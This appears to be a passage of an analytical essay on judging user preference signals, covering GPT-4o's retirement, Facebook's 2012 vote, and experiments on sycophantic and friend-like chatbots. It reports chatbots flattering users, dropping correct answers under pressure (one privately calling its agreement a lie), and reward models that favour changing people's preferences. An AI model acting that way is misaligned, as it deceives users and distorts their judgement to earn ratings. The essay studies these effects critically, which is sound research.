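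But even the corrected figure of 2 per cent, twenty times the published one, is a small minority. The campaigners' objection shows that the published figure understates demand among people with access, but not that most of them wanted the model.

OpenAI had also influenced the figure. It had said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, but it also decided which model was the default, who could use the old one and how many clicks it took to find. The campaigners argue that the automatic switching also drove people away. A company that makes a product harder to reach should expect usage to fall, so it can't treat all of the fall as evidence that people don't want the product.

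A petition records support but not opposition, and signatories need not use the product. Some may have been free users who lost GPT-4o in August, so the usage figure excluded them even though they wanted the model back. If every signature had come from a different daily GPT-4o user, signatories would have been 20 per cent of those users on the lower estimate and 2.5 per cent on the higher one. They would have been one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

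The two numbers also measure different things, since usage shows which model people chose on a given day and signatures show support for keeping the old model available. Someone who prefers the new model may still want others to have the old one, or may want it withdrawn because she thinks it harms them. To find out what most users wanted, OpenAI would have had to survey a random sample of them, including free users, and explain the costs and risks of keeping the old model, though many would probably have had no opinion.

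GPT-4o's retirement is best described as overriding a minority with strong feelings, because there is no good evidence that a majority opposed it. User counts are also a poor measure of what was at stake for that minority. One user told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, while a mother alleged in a lawsuit that it had coached her son towards it. A count gives each claim no more weight than a mild preference about tone, and it leaves out people who have died or given up on the product.

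In its press release, the campaign reports a survey of 604 people in which 75 per cent of users said that GPT-4o had increased their real-world connections. The campaign's supporters ran the survey, and people whom the model had harmed had less reason to take part. The campaign also cites Lai as finding that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance, but Lai compared posts and did not follow users over time. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. The figure rose to 51.6 per cent where the wording was most coercive, but there were only 31 such posts. Lai presents all of these findings as associations.

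### Why did OpenAI retire the model?

OpenAI said it was retiring old models so that it could concentrate on the ones most people used. It said that users had told it what they liked about GPT-4o, that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that almost everyone had switched to them. The announcement did not give safety as a reason.

Officials gave another reason in internal meetings, saying that OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives, according to people the Wall Street Journal described as briefed on the decision. Lawyers suing the company said their lawsuits had pushed it to act. A California judge had just consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Small presents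 the lawsuits as part of OpenAI's reasoning, but TechRadar points out that the company had not officially said so. The campaigners alleged that OpenAI had promised to keep the model in order to hold on to subscribers over the holidays.

The relevance of usage depends on which reason was decisive. If the aim was to save resources, low usage is directly relevant. If the model was dangerous, low usage makes withdrawal less disruptive but doesn't justify it, and high usage would have made the danger worse. None of the reported reasons was mainly about keeping users able to choose well later.

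Some users could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers build on its models, but this took some technical skill or a third-party service. Wu also notes that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on 17 February, four days after the retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported in October that the campaign was still going and that the oldest remaining version would leave the API on 23 October. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it without the company's help.

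### Facebook's users vote to keep their vote

Facebook is a clearer example of a company overruling a recorded majority. From 2009 it let users vote on some policy changes, but the result was binding only if more than 30 per cent of users took part. In late 2012 it proposed new versions of its Statement of Rights and Responsibilities and its Data Use Policy that would, among other things, abolish the votes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments triggered a vote on the proposal.

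Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141, or 88 per cent, wanted to keep Facebook's existing documents, according to the audited result in Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). But Facebook had more than a billion users, so only about one in 1,500 voted. The vote needed some 300 million participants to be binding, so Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the proposed changes. It had done the same in June, when 87 per cent of 342,632 voters opposed an earlier set of changes, according to Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

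How much does the 88 per cent reveal about the other billion users? If the voters had been a random sample, it would have been almost exactly right, since a random sample of only 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about three percentage points. But the voters had selected themselves. If a share *r* of users votes and a share *p* of voters objects, the share of all users who object must lie between

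*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

In the December vote, that range is from about 0.06 per cent to 99.99 per cent, so without further assumptions we can infer almost nothing about the majority from the vote. For the invented company's poll about the panel and reset button, the range is 14 to 94 per cent.

It is more useful to calculate how much turnout would have to differ between the two sides to reverse the result. Among Facebook's voters, objectors outnumbered supporters by 7.4 to 1, so they would be a minority of all users only if they were more than 7.4 times as likely to vote. That is quite possible when so few people voted. In the invented poll the ratio is only 2.3 to 1, so a smaller difference in turnout could reverse the result. If 28 per cent of users who wanted the feature removed responded, but only 12 per cent of those who didn't, the company would have got the same result even if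 its users were evenly split.

Facebook's turnout threshold made the vote harder to interpret. Supporters of the changes did better by not voting, since the company could adopt the changes if turnout stayed below 30 per cent. Objectors who realised that 300 million votes were out of reach had little reason to vote either. Missing supporters would push the 88 per cent vote against the changes too high, and missing objectors would push it too low. Even meeting the threshold wouldn't have shown what most users wanted, because with turnout just above 30 per cent, slightly more than 15 per cent of users could have decided the result.

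Users also had to choose between whole sets of documents, and the proposals covered both the sharing of data with Facebook's affiliates and the right to vote. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) explains that keeping the existing documents would have preserved the right to vote. Some people, however, may have cared only about their data.

Facebook had a reasonable case for ignoring the result. It had published the rule in advance, emailed users about the vote and revised its proposals after reading their comments. According to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*, Facebook argued that the votes should end because the threshold became harder to reach as membership grew. But that can be a reason to change the rule rather than abolish the vote, for example by lowering the threshold or polling a random sample of users.

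Facebook applied its turnout threshold when voters opposed the company, but it had waived the threshold in 2009, when most voters supported its new policy. Only 0.32 per cent of users voted that year, and about three-quarters of them chose the policy. Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and accept the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook also planned to lower the threshold, and that researchers had already called the process "democracy theatre".

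After the 2012 decision, Facebook users could still comment on future changes but could no longer vote on them. Wanting to protect users' later choices would therefore have given Facebook a reason to follow the people who voted. So a concern for later choices can support deferring to an apparent majority as well as overruling it.

### When people use something they wish did not exist

Usage can mislead even when everyone has access and flattery plays no part. Economists usually measure a product's value to a person by how much she would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure fails when a popular product makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student who quits a social media platform by herself, for example, may miss the jokes and invitations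 her friends share there.

Some invented sums show how this can happen. Suppose a student values life without the platform, for herself and everyone else, at $0. Using it along with everyone else is worth −$20 to her, because it wastes her time. Being the only one without it is worth −$70. Then

value of staying while others stay = −20 − (−70) = $50

value of the platform's existence = −20 − 0 = −$20.

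A user might demand $50 to leave by herself but pay $20 for everyone to leave together. A company that looks at her usage will think she is a loyal customer.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with college students and two platforms, TikTok and Instagram. The students had financial incentives, so they were not just answering hypothetical questions. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms benefited users. When the researchers included the effect on people who don't use the platforms, they estimated a loss instead. In an earlier version of the study, from 2023, they reported that "large shares" of active users preferred that each platform did not exist.

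The result may not apply to everyone, because college students spend much of their time with people their own age who use the same platforms, and so may lose more than others would by leaving alone. The study also doesn't imply that users of every popular product are trapped. GPT-4o is not an obvious example, because one person's attachment to a chatbot doesn't usually make her friends worse off if they don't have it. An AI writing tool could be a better example if students on a competitive course use it mainly because they expect the others to.

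The study gives overseers some reason to doubt usage figures, but it doesn't justify guessing what users want. The researchers learned what students wanted by giving them a choice that the market doesn't offer. An overseer that suspects a collective trap can offer users a similar choice before it restricts anything.

### How to check a signal for faults

The cases suggest six faults to look for in any rating, vote, petition or usage figure. Each can be checked for, though some tests are slow or expensive.

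| Fault | How it misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People with strong feelings respond, and people who have left do not | Survey a random sample, pursue those who don't answer, and include former users |
| Low turnout | The silent users could reverse the result | Calculate how different they would have to be, then question some of them |
| Bots and duplicates | A few accounts look like a crowd | Count people instead of posts, remove automated accounts, and see whether the result holds |
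| Question wording | The answer depends on the phrasing, or on what else is in the bundle | Give random groups different wordings, and ask about each part separately |
| Short horizon | People rate an answer before its effects appear | Run the A/B test for months, and ask people later about choices they made earlier |
| Missing alternatives | People pick the least bad option available | Offer a random group the missing option, or ask what they would want if everyone else changed too |

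In the invented case, the company could apply most of these tests in a few weeks. It could pick 2,000 users at random and keep contacting them until most had replied. It could ask about the panel and the reset button separately, describe what each does, and include an off switch as an option. It could tell half the sample that the panel "shows the best opposing view" and the other half that it "adds a second opinion you did not ask for". If support for removal shifts by 20 points between the two wordings, many users have no settled view, and the company shouldn't treat either figure as their decision.

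Bots are harder to deal with because researchers may not be able to identify them. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in the sample and treated them as part of the public debate. That is reasonable when studying what people read under a hashtag, but it would be a mistake when estimating how many people hold a view. A company can check whether signatories have accounts and have used the product recently, but it should do so without exposing critics to retaliation.

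An overseer should choose its tests before it sees the results, and apply them whatever the results are. Every real signal has faults, and an overseer that doesn't do this will find them only in the signals it dislikes. OpenAI's usage figure and the campaigners' survey both look weak on who had a chance to be counted. A fault in a signal is not evidence for the opposite view. If a poll in favour of removing the panel turns out to be worthless, the company still doesn't know whether most users want to keep it.

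*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, relays a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, longer trials have a weakness, because a year of high ratings might partly measure the model's effect on the people rating it. The warning isn't evidence that GPT-4o had this effect, and many of GPT-4o's supporters gave practical reasons unrelated to attachment. One way to check would be to have each group in an A/B test use both versions for several months, in opposite orders, and then choose. If people mostly prefer whichever version they had first, their ratings reflect habit or attachment at least as much as quality.

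## Can an AI system distort what its users want?

A chatbot can earn high ratings by changing the people who rate it. Randomised experiments can check for this by comparing similar people who used different chatbots. The main experiments so far have studied chatbots that agree with users too readily and chatbots that act like a friend. Both kinds of behaviour can change people's judgements or wishes. Showing that a change is a distortion is harder, because it depends on whether the person would reject the change if she understood how it came about.

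### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's behaviour 39 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of these cases.

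The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, registering their analysis plans in advance. Some participants got sycophantic replies, which endorsed their side of a conflict, and others got replies that disapproved. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the first group's ratings differed from the second's.

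| Study | What participants did | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma, and read a reply with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| 2b | Did the same, believing that the reply came from a person or from an AI system | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
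| 3 | Discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in study 3, the most realistic of the studies. Even there, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on willingness to repair ran from −0.75 to −0.22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Half of the messages that the sycophantic group wrote to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters of the other group's.

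Participants nonetheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more, and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13 per cent higher. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the reply came from an AI system made a detectable difference to how people judged the conflict.

### The choice of comparison

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the human baselines, arguing that highly rated online comments may not capture real social life, where people are likely to flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that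 no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Meng's objection bears on whether models flatter more than people do, but it doesn't undermine the three experiments, which compared one chatbot's replies with another's.

A more serious problem with the experiments is that the comparison group received disapproving replies rather than balanced ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. But we still can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In study 3, the researchers also had no independent judgment of who had been at fault. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have misled them.

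The closest thing to a replication comes from an overlapping team. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

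Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others, their intellectual humility or their emotional wellbeing.

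*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot, the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to consult one. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions involved real money. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and people made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected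 the gap to grow.

The likely explanation is that the chatbot also mentioned things that people had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. In their experiment, extra flattery removed the chatbot's benefit but did not leave people with more extreme choices than those who had no chatbot. These results may not carry over to a quarrel with a sister, though, because a person's view of herself is less at stake in a conversation about a $3 gift.

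The two teams seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) supports this reading. Its participants mostly rated strongly flattering replies as less warm than moderately supportive ones, although warmth ratings rose again somewhat for the most flattering replies about conflicts in personal relationships.

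### Sycophancy in newer models

Many of the models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, but the problem persists. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini, so the newest was no better than the oldest.

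Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, put newer models under much heavier pressure. An AI system played a user who argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns without backing down. GPT-5.6 Terra failed to state the correct position or later abandoned it in 65 per cent of conversations, compared with 74 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 92 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 97 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within the first five turns, the rates ranged from 25 to 51 per cent. The models resisted better when the user was defending a stereotype. Few real users argue this doggedly, so the figures don't show how often ordinary people get a sycophantic answer. But they suggest that short tests understate the problem, particularly for people who have long conversations.

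### Four weeks with a chatbot that acts like a friend

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a different behaviour over a longer period. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. They created five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B by varying a multiplier, λ, that set the vector's strength. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal. At λ = +1 it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and behaved as though it cared about the relationship.

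In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. About half of the gap closed because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest because they warmed to the others. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A developer that trains a model on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking one later. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 update.

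Attachment, by contrast, increased. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month. This sadness increased in every group but faster in theirs, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of these versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by nearly 6 points. People who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

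Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the drive to seek or continue it *wanting*. The two usually go together, but they can come apart, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month:

- 45.2 per cent liked the model more and wanted it more.
- 18.1 per cent liked it less and wanted it less.
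- 13.8 per cent liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show the dependency pattern. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on usage figures.

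This conclusion depends on treating sadness at the end of a conversation as a measure of wanting. People can be sad to lose something without craving it, and attachment also grows in a long friendship as the novelty fades. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but reply that healthy relationships also bring a deeper sense of being understood, which declined in their trial. But averaged over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 10 points higher on feeling understood than other users did. The researchers also set how often people talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether wanting would have led them to use it more than they meant to.

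The trial found no measurable benefit to wellbeing. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over one month. Users felt slightly better straight after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. The trial provides little evidence about people who were already unwell, or about effects after a year.

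Liking and attachment both peaked near λ = 0.5, rather than with the most relationship-seeking version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. If that is right, a company that made its assistant somewhat friendlier could expect both higher ratings and more attached users.

### What the experiments support

The results give companies good reason to reduce sycophancy and to distrust ratings collected after a single conversation, but much weaker reason to discount what a particular user says she wants. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they go on to do. Someone who feels sure of herself after a chat may still call her sister the next morning. Conlon and Schwardmann observed real choices, but most were worth only a few dollars.

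Averages also hide people who benefit. Suppose a woman blames herself whenever her partner loses his temper, and a chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong. She would score as feeling more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship on Cheng and colleagues' scales, and she might be better off for both. The 13.8 per cent of Kirk and colleagues' participants who liked the model more without wanting it more also seem to have been unharmed. An override that applies to everyone would take the chatbot's warmth away from these people too.

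Wanting warmth is not a distortion either. Someone who lives alone may know exactly what a chatbot is and still prefer one that asks about her day. Study 2a suggests that a developer can often keep the warm tone, because tone by itself did not change how people judged their conflicts, whereas endorsing their behaviour did. Evidence against endorsement is not yet evidence against friendliness, so an overseer who has it should restrict only the endorsement.

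The experiments make the suspicion that engineers at the invented company have about the poll more plausible, since even one conversation can make people surer that they are right. But the longest trial lasted four weeks, and none measured how much people wanted to hear opposing views.

### Advertising, friendship and education

People often change what others want, and we usually still regard the resulting wishes as those people's own. Advertisers do this for money, as AI companies may, but adults can usually recognise an advertisement and allow for the seller's interest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that their participants may have discounted the chatbot's agreement in the same way. Flattery is harder to discount when its source seems impartial. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and in study 2b flattery had a stronger effect on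 those who thought its source was more objective.

Friends flatter each other too, and few people would want a friend who never took their side. But a friend usually has to live with the results. If she encourages you to stop speaking to your sister, she may have to see you both at a wedding. You probably also have other friends who will disagree with her. A chatbot doesn't have to live with the results, and if your friends all consult the same one, they may repeat its advice to you.

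Education is meant to change what people value. A student who takes up the cello can't know what she will come to love, so she can't agree to that exact change in advance. But she knows she is being taught, she can argue with her teacher, and afterwards she can usually explain what she learned to hear in the music. (Children don't choose to go to school, which is partly why we care whether they approve of it as adults.) A chatbot that changes someone's mind by raising a point she had missed acts much like a teacher, even if it also praises her question.

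### Four tests for distortion

The comparison suggests four signs that an AI system may have distorted what a user wants: the influence was hidden, the user rejects it after learning about it, the user's preference reverses after a break from the system, and the user ends up worse off by their own standards. Each sign can mislead when taken alone.

A route is hidden if the person can't see it affecting her. According to Stanford University (2026), participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that this makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. In a starker example from Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but after repeated pressure it agreed with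 the user that the lights weigh cars. In its written reasoning, which the simulated user could not see, the model described agreeing as a lie. A company can test for a hidden route by asking users to predict how the assistant affects them and comparing their predictions with the measured effect. But many harmless influences, such as the music in a restaurant, are also hidden.

Disclosure also bears on the other half of the definition, whether the person would object. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The flattery may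 have worked despite the warning, as earlier research on insincere flattery in marketing would suggest, or people may have considered the warning and stood by their view. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a general warning given in advance doesn't tell people how the chatbot affected them individually.

The researchers told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to side with them, but only after collecting their answers. A better test would have asked the same questions again after this explanation, to see who changed their mind. The explanation must be neutral, since people who hear that a machine has manipulated them will probably object whatever it did. A second group should therefore get an equally detailed account of how a balanced chatbot had influenced them.

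A company could test for reversal by giving some users a neutral assistant for a couple of months and seeing whether their earlier preferences return. The break shouldn't be too short, because people may want something most just after losing it. A preference that fades during the break probably depended on continued exposure. That dependence isn't always bad, since people who stop playing the cello may also lose their taste for it. Distorted preferences may also survive the break, since propaganda can have lasting effects.

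The last test is whether people do worse by standards they set themselves. Kirk and colleagues used standard health questionnaires, which may not cover what a particular user cares about. The lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial is closer to this test, because people were judging their own lives, but the difference was a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. A company could ask new users what they hope the assistant will help them with, such as sleeping better or quarrelling less with a teenage son, and check a year later. It would need to record the answers at the start, because the assistant may change people's standards as well as their wishes.

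A change in what users want is very likely a distortion, whether or not it reverses, if it goes unnoticed, most people reject it once they understand it, and it leaves them worse off by their own standards. But it may not have changed the result of the vote. Suppose the invented company runs such a trial, and 70 per cent of users with the flattering assistant want the panel and reset button removed, compared with 60 per cent of users with a neutral one. The flattering assistant has then changed the answers of at least ten users in every hundred. The company can't tell which users those are, and a majority would have wanted the panel and button removed anyway.

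## Which preferences count after a system has changed them, and may the change be undone?

Suppose the invented company could identify every user whose wishes its flattering assistant had changed. It would still have to decide whether to follow their current wishes or their earlier ones. People who change their minds are normally entitled to act on their new views, but a company that always follows the latest view can get the answer it wants by changing people first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem mathematically and compares eight ways of dealing with it.

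### A model of changing preferences

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a score, which comes from a fixed rule called a reward function. When the system serves people, the reward function stands for what they want, so the model assumes that their wants never change. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

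M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

- S is the set of situations that can arise.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. A state of mind, θ, includes anything that affects how she judges the system, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action.
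- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it turns situation s into s′.

Because T covers states of mind as well as situations, an action can change the person who will judge the next one. If the system plans H steps ahead (its *horizon*), its total score is

Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This formula is incomplete until the designer decides which θ to use at each step. It could be the person's state of mind at that step (θₜ), at the start (θ₀) or at the end. The choice doesn't matter if the same plan is best as judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no plan is best from all of them.

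### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at +10. The converted Bob scores the content at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system judges each step by the views Bob holds at that step, the totals are as follows.

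| Horizon | Always show the content | Always do nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Show it |

Plans that mix the two actions do worse than the better plan in each row. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert Bob, although he objects at the start, because it loses points for his objection once and gains points for his approval at every later step. A stronger objection only means that the system must plan further ahead before it converts him. If the first exposure lost it 1,000 points instead of 100, it would need to plan at least thirteen steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with two states of mind and no way back from the second. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change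 than it could be without it, a system that judges by current preferences and plans far enough ahead will change the person.

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait raises a reader's immediate interest but later lowers her trust, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

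Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which learn to maximise clicks over time come close to judging by current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which is closer to judging by final preferences because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Judging by final preferences gives a system even more licence to influence people. If only Bob's final view counts, a system that looks one step ahead scores 100 points by converting him and 10 by leaving him as he is.

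Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems safer, but the result depends on what he wanted when the company first learned his preferences. The original Bob gives −100 to every showing, so the system leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, then under the same rule, the system would show him conspiracy content forever and pull him back if he began to drift out of it by himself. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he will probably ask to stay there.

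A rule based on initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step, but the system keeps urging him to write to satisfy a wish he no longer has.

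### Eight ways to keep score

The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The third column assumes that Bob starts with his original views and that the system plans at least three steps ahead, unless the objective allows only one.

| Objective | What it counts | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each step | Converted | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
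| Final reward | Her view at the end | Converted, even in one step | Ignores everything she thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Her view at the start | Left alone | Locks in whatever she thought then, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The views she would have had at each step without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for improving on those views, and still pushes Derek |
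| Constrained real-time reward | Her view at each step, but only among plans that leave her views developing as they would have without the system | Left alone | Rules out teaching, and often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her view of the next step only | Left alone | Still chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of views that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
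| ParetoUD | Every view she could come to hold, each with a veto | Left alone | One dissenting view can block everything |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among these plans, the system picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. This allows influence that the person would welcome in every state of mind, which may include some teaching. In Bob's case it allows none, because the original Bob prefers inaction to any conspiracy content.

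Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the two objectives most likely to keep the system from acting. The others all permit bad influence in at least one example. Under myopic reward, for instance, the system leaves the original Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy content to Bob if he already believes it. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction and so give designers little guidance. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is more reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories than for a school.

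### Corruption and growth look the same

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. In this state, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she has more energy, scores nudges at +100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

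Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But any rule based only on the structure and the scores must treat them alike, so it can't get Diana off the sofa without also converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues question the argument that the system should perhaps convert Bob because the converted Bob would gain so much. They reply that it assumes we can add up scores over time and compare the scores of different selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The original Bob also can't protect himself by reporting a bigger objection. If he raised it in proportion to the horizon, the converted Bob could raise his own score in return, and both could keep doing so indefinitely.

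A better response is that the model omits what separates the two cases. Diana may have hired the trainer for this purpose, can see what it is doing, and can switch it off. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, and he might be appalled to learn why the system chose them. These differences concern how the preferences changed, which is why the definition of distortion used here depends on that process. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that designers could elicit and record everything relevant. Knowing how a preference changed also doesn't settle every case. When Diana is tired, she may have a good reason to want an evening off, and a trainer that overrules her is being paternalistic.

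### A manufactured majority

The model could also describe a group, Carroll and colleagues suggest, with the combined preferences of its members in place of one person's. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 300 favour a new feature and 700 oppose it. The company introduces it anyway. Each week the system converts 5 per cent of the remaining opponents, and nobody changes back. After n weeks, the number in favour is

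1,000 − 700 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Week | Users in favour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 |
| 6 | 485 |
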